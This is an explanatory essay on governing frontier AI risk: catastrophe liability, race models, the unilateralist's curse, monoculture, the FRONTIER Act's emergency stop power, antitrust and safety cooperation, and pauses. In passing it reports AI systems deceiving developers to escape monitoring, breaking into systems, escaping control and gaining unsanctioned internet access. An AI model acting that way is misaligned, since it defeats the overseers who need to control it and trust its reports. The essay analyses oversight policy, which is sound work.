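A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would build on this shared interest by making AI companies partly liable for one another's catastrophes, giving each a reason to watch its rivals and share safety research. But five AI developers would each owe over $3 billion to match the pool of American nuclear owners, who can spread a loss over more than 90 reactors. The developers might also have to pay just after the accident had caused their own share prices to collapse.

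CSIS also points out that reactors stand in known places under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This makes it harder to decide what counts as a single accident, though it is less of a problem for a scheme limited to catastrophes caused directly by a frontier developer's own systems. An industry report that CSIS cites suggests $500 million of private cover per developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the federal government paying for losses above that.

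### Damage that nobody could pay for

Governments can also cover only limited losses. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about three years of federal revenue. No pool of developers could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale, and the government could compensate victims only by taxing or borrowing from many of the same people.

Weil would make developers pay extra damages for near misses, before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system deceived its users and caused a small harm, a court could add a penalty for the much larger disaster the same behaviour might have caused. The size of disaster these penalties can cover depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the penalties can cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure, or $20 trillion if that limit is $20 billion. With ten near misses per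 catastrophe, they can cover only $200 billion.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these risks well and warns that American courts might find such penalties unconstitutional. Trout instead proposes a government fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts. To encourage honesty, a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. But if most experts share the same mistake, honest answers could still produce the wrong fee.

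Human extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate, and nobody to collect a bond. A government could still charge a fee beforehand, but it would have no sound basis for the amount. If it valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. The fee for a training run should then be $80 billion if the run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but $80 million if the chance is one in a billion. Nobody can measure the difference between those two chances, and insurers will never have past claims to help them estimate it.

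Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, the law may need to require approval before release, as the FDA does for medicines. Whoever gave that approval would have to decide what chance of extinction was acceptable, without any market price to go by.

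## Systemic risk among competing developers

An approval like the FDA's covers one product from one company. A regulator could judge every AI model correctly by its own standard and still miss dangers that arise between companies. Competition may push all the developers to do only the minimum the rules require. One bad decision among many may be enough to cause a disaster. All the developers may also depend on the same faulty component, which looks harmless to an inspector who visits one company at a time.

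### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so a weak team can catch up by dropping precautions. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

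Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own skill or any rival's. The *n* teams all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × e. But the team might have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(e*n*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety. More rivals and more enmity therefore both lower safety.

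The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the largest possible gap in skill is twice the advantage from dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

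A race between developers is usually safest when none of them knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety precautions to stay in front.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

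The model has no overseer, but it is easy to add one. Suppose an inspector requires a safety level of at least 0.9. Five teams that would otherwise have chosen 0.4 now all choose 0.9, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%. The remaining 10% risk persists even though every team complies, and no team would go above 0.9 alone because it would fall behind the others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release models every few months, lose customers if their products misbehave, and can cause accidents without being in the lead, so the percentages don't indicate the actual risk. The result about knowledge is still a useful warning for people who write disclosure laws. Rivals learn about a danger when they read that a safeguard failed. If they read a detailed report of what an unreleased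 model can do, they also learn how far behind they are.

### Racing to AGI

Countries can race as well as companies, and they have no common overseer to set a minimum standard. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes such a race but first sets out the case for it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Some add that safety researchers need more capable models to study, so slowing down would also slow safety research.

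If the supporters are right, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both score 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both race than if neither does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these scores leave out most of the danger. A race makes it more likely that AI will escape human control, that someone will misuse it to seize power, or that a country will start a war to stop a rival from winning. Suppose these dangers lower each country's score by 1.5 whenever either one races. A country that races alone now scores 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing too (0.5) than by holding back (−1.5).

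With those scores, each country should hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so the disagreement is mostly about what the other country will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they don't think China is certain to, and they point out that an American race could change that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found that China did not appear set on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A reader who is less sure about China's plans could accept their account of the dangers and still favour keeping a lead.

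Rendall and colleagues also argue, in some tension with the 2013 model, that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war. Not knowing who is ahead might therefore make companies more careful and governments more reckless. Inspectors could help with both problems if they could confirm that a rival was following safety rules without revealing how good its models were, but it is hard to check compliance without seeing what the models can do.

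### The unilateralist's curse

A group of developers can make too many dangerous decisions even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. Suppose ten developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%. An inspector who examined only one developer could miss this risk, because each is careful and right 95% of the time.

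*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. It arises whenever each member of a group can act alone and one action is enough to affect them all. The most optimistic member then decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the more badly mistaken that member is likely to be. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

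"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that when several people could each take the same action alone, each should become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence before anyone acts. If that isn't possible, each can ask whether the action would still look worthwhile if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the paper's model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With four decision-makers, each should wait until the estimate is above zero by one standard deviation, the typical size of an error. To keep their combined chance of a wrong release at 5%, ten developers would each need an error rate of about 0.5%.

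The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form: when every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council's vetoes as a possible example. Letting developers veto one another's releases would therefore replace the risk that one developer releases something harmful with the risk that one blocks something beneficial. Vetoes among overseers have the same effect.

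*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that acting without society's consent usually does more good than harm. The scientists who sent documents to critics of the Atomic Energy Commission are a good example from the history of oversight. They acted without permission, and most organisations would probably have voted against letting them. But the size and permanence of the possible harm matter more than how often people are right. The case for conformity is much stronger for open-weight releases than for criticism, because a developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model can't get the copies back, while someone who publishes a mistaken report can correct it.

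As with overseers, a shared test changes the figures. If all ten developers rely on one test that is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a bad release falls from 40% to 5%, but when the test is wrong, all ten will release.

### Too little variety

Researchers use the term "monoculture" to describe many people relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The usual worry is about rare failures, as in the earlier insurance example, where one AI model caused losses at 1,000 businesses at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

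In one model, two companies each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both companies the same ranking. If both use it, the company that chooses second has to take the next applicant on that ranking, without an independent assessment of the people who are left.

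Suppose there are three applicants, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to an employer. With a standard model of ranking errors, recruiters who put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and an algorithm that does so 60% of the time, give the companies these average results:

| A company's method | If its rival uses recruiters | If its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | $62,100 | $61,400 |
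| The algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each company does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each earns $61,800, less than the $62,100 each would have earned if both had used their less accurate recruiters. A buyer who tested the algorithm on its own would have correctly found it better than a recruiter, but would have missed this loss.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and a much more accurate algorithm would have left both companies better off. The theorem shows that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions, but it doesn't show that the loss is usually large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

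Raghavan has since become less worried about the problem too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the employers use. They accept that a variety of algorithms provides more information than one equally good algorithm. But someone could combine those algorithms into one that might do at least as well, though Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical.

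The argument about jobs doesn't apply to safety, because the number of accidents isn't fixed. If five developers use the same monitoring software and it has a flaw, all five can fail on the same day. The idea of combining algorithms does apply. If one official set of tests included methods from several independent teams, all developers could use it and keep much of the variety, but they would still depend on whoever chose the methods.

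### A body that watches the whole system

Inspectors can't see any of these dangers by visiting one company, so somebody has to compare companies. American financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when each agency watched its own firms and none was responsible for the whole system. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its ten voting members run other financial regulators. Those regulators keep their own powers, so the council is closer to a lead agency than to a single authority.

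The council's strongest power is to put a large financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It used this power on AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. GE sold most of its finance business, and the council released GE Capital in 2016. This is probably the council's best result, since GE became less dangerous to everyone else without anyone breaking it up. MetLife sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favor in 2016, partly because the council hadn't considered what the decision would cost the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies under this supervision.

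The Financial Stability Oversight Council has also put pressure on its own members. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission was too divided to propose new rules for money market funds, which investors had rushed to leave in 2008. The council published its own proposals, and the commission adopted new rules in 2014. Those rules didn't stop investors from rushing out again in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to step in. The council also didn't prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, whose customers, many of them in the same industry, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

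This record suggests that a council can notice dangers and embarrass a slow regulator, but can do little if its members don't act, or if a court or a new administration disagrees with it. An AI council would have the same weakness. It could still collect information that nobody has now, such as which developers share a testing tool and how long each spends testing a model before release. If every developer cut its testing from eight weeks to six because the others had, each might still be following its own framework, and only someone with all the figures would see that they were racing each other.

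Shared incident reports would provide some of that information. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to tell the new Under Secretary for AI Security about any theft of model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, or model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company might dismiss a case of deception as a fluke if it didn't know that four other companies had reported similar cases. One company's report can also help others find their own problems. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

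The Under Secretary could warn other developers about a flaw without naming the company or describing how capable its model was. That would avoid some of the harm that the race model predicts from too much knowledge. Companies may still be reluctant to report flaws if they expect a fine. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it can't punish them.

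### A narrow emergency power

Councils and reports work too slowly if a model is already out of control. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and it must meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order and could follow it with a final one:

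| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary judgment that the risk exists | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | Up to 90 days |
| Can the Secretary repeat it? | Only if the facts are materially different | Yes, any number of times, with a new finding each time |
| Who can overturn it | The Secretary, after a hearing | A federal court in Washington |

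The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was imminent. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show enough evidence for the order, but could also choose the hearing officer and would make the decision.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary stopped a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, a court might never decide whether the Secretary had a good reason. Judges could cancel a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, not because they would have weighed the evidence differently, and the order would normally stay in force while they decided. Breaking an order could cost $10 million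 a day, and breaking one deliberately could lead to up to ten years in prison.

For those 45 days, the Secretary would have almost sole authority over whether a model must stop. The limits make this much safer than a permanent power. The Secretary could stop a model but not use it or order its release. Congress would receive each order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would prevent a repeat of some improvised measures, though a president could still press the Secretary for an order or appoint a more willing Secretary.

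A Secretary could misuse the power to help a favoured company, since 45 days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. Unlimited renewals increase this danger. A hearing officer from outside the department or a short court review within the first two weeks would guard against this with little added burden.

The limits mostly prevent the Secretary from acting without good reason and do much less about a Secretary who fails to act. According to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require a licensed verifier (IVO) that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary wouldn't have to issue an order, and no other federal official could issue one. Congress could require the Secretary to explain each refusal within a few days, so that someone else would at least know a verifier had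 reported a risk.

Section 8 also covers one developer's conduct at a time. It would work well against a model that was hacking into hospitals. If every company were shortening its tests in a race, that would probably not count as an imminent risk from any of them. If five developers shared a flaw, the Secretary would have to show that each one's models presented the risk.

The bill went to two House committees in July (LegiScan 2026, *US HB9925*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling for the House to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

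### When rivals may cooperate on safety

Developers could also slow a race by agreeing among themselves. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But competition law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. According to Lawfare, they judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms to it. Sharing details of a hacking attempt would probably pass this test easily. A joint pause is a hard case because customers would have to wait for better products, while most of the benefit would go to people who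 aren't customers.

The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to the idea that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that this was an argument for Congress, not a defence under the Sherman Act. Developers who defended an agreement to pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Their defence would be stronger if they could show that the pause let them develop safeguards that customers wanted.

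Companies have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024 and asked for ideas about new ones in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). In-house lawyers therefore won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies even about security, Just Security reports. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). But in July the division resumed reviewing companies' plans in advance (the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, 2026), so a developer could now ask before it cooperates.

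In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company wouldn't wait for one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026), and the alleged victims are paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The consumers will have to show that the companies actually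 agreed, since each may decide to slow down for its own reasons.

Opinions differ on whether Congress should exempt AI companies' safety cooperation from antitrust law. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law is already enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion.

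### The carmakers' small tanks

European carmakers have shown how cooperation can weaken safety. Large diesel cars need a tank of fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. A bigger tank allows more thorough cleaning but takes up boot space. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed to limit their tank sizes. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that tanks in the European market averaged 16 litres, 13 litres too small to meet the legal limit on pollution.

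Alé-Chilet and colleagues show that it makes sense for companies to agree to break a rule only if agreeing reduces the penalty each expects. Otherwise, if small tanks are more profitable, each company could fit them alone. Suppose a carmaker would gain €40 million by cheating alone but has a 50% chance of paying a €100 million penalty. It expects to lose €10 million, so it complies. If three carmakers cheat together, each might gain only €35 million, because none takes customers from the others. But if the chance of the penalty falls to 30%, each expects to come out €5 million ahead.

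The penalty can fall because no honest rival among the three will report the cheating, and because a small tank looks less suspicious when other companies' tanks are small too. Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry, and the public may blame each company less. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that cooperation reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €150 million to €571 million. Car buyers gained some boot space, but after counting the extra pollution, society lost between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion. The ranges are wide because they depend on guesses about what size of tank the companies would have chosen without the agreement.

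The European Commission ruled in 2021 that the agreement between the carmakers broke competition law, although they hadn't fixed prices. Competition law therefore supported the pollution rules in this case. A broad exemption for anything companies called technical or safety cooperation might have protected the carmakers.

AI developers could make the same kind of agreement. If they all agreed that an expensive test was unnecessary, an overseer who compared them would see nothing unusual. A narrow exemption from competition law could allow agreements that set a minimum, such as not releasing a model until it passes a named test, but not agreements that limit how much safety work anyone does. It could also require companies to publish the terms and let officials attend the meetings. Even a minimum can harm competition if large companies choose one that smaller rivals can't afford, so officials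 would have to ask what each requirement achieves.

### Pausing alone and agreeing between governments

A developer can pause alone without an exemption. Axios reported that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

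The pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, because OpenAI, a leading company, stopped twice without a promise that its rivals would do the same. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI lost little of its position. They also followed problems in its own systems, which it had good reason to fix. A six-month pause over a danger that all developers shared would be a much harder test. The pauses also did not address the unilateralist's curse, because OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

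Governments can set minimum standards for all developers, and a company that slows down because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its rivals. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

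The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two countries that matter most in a race to AGI. Disclosure and independent checks would also give each country some evidence that the other was holding back. But G20 agreements don't normally bind anyone, and each country would have to write the principles into its own laws. Britain hasn't done so yet, and Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill.
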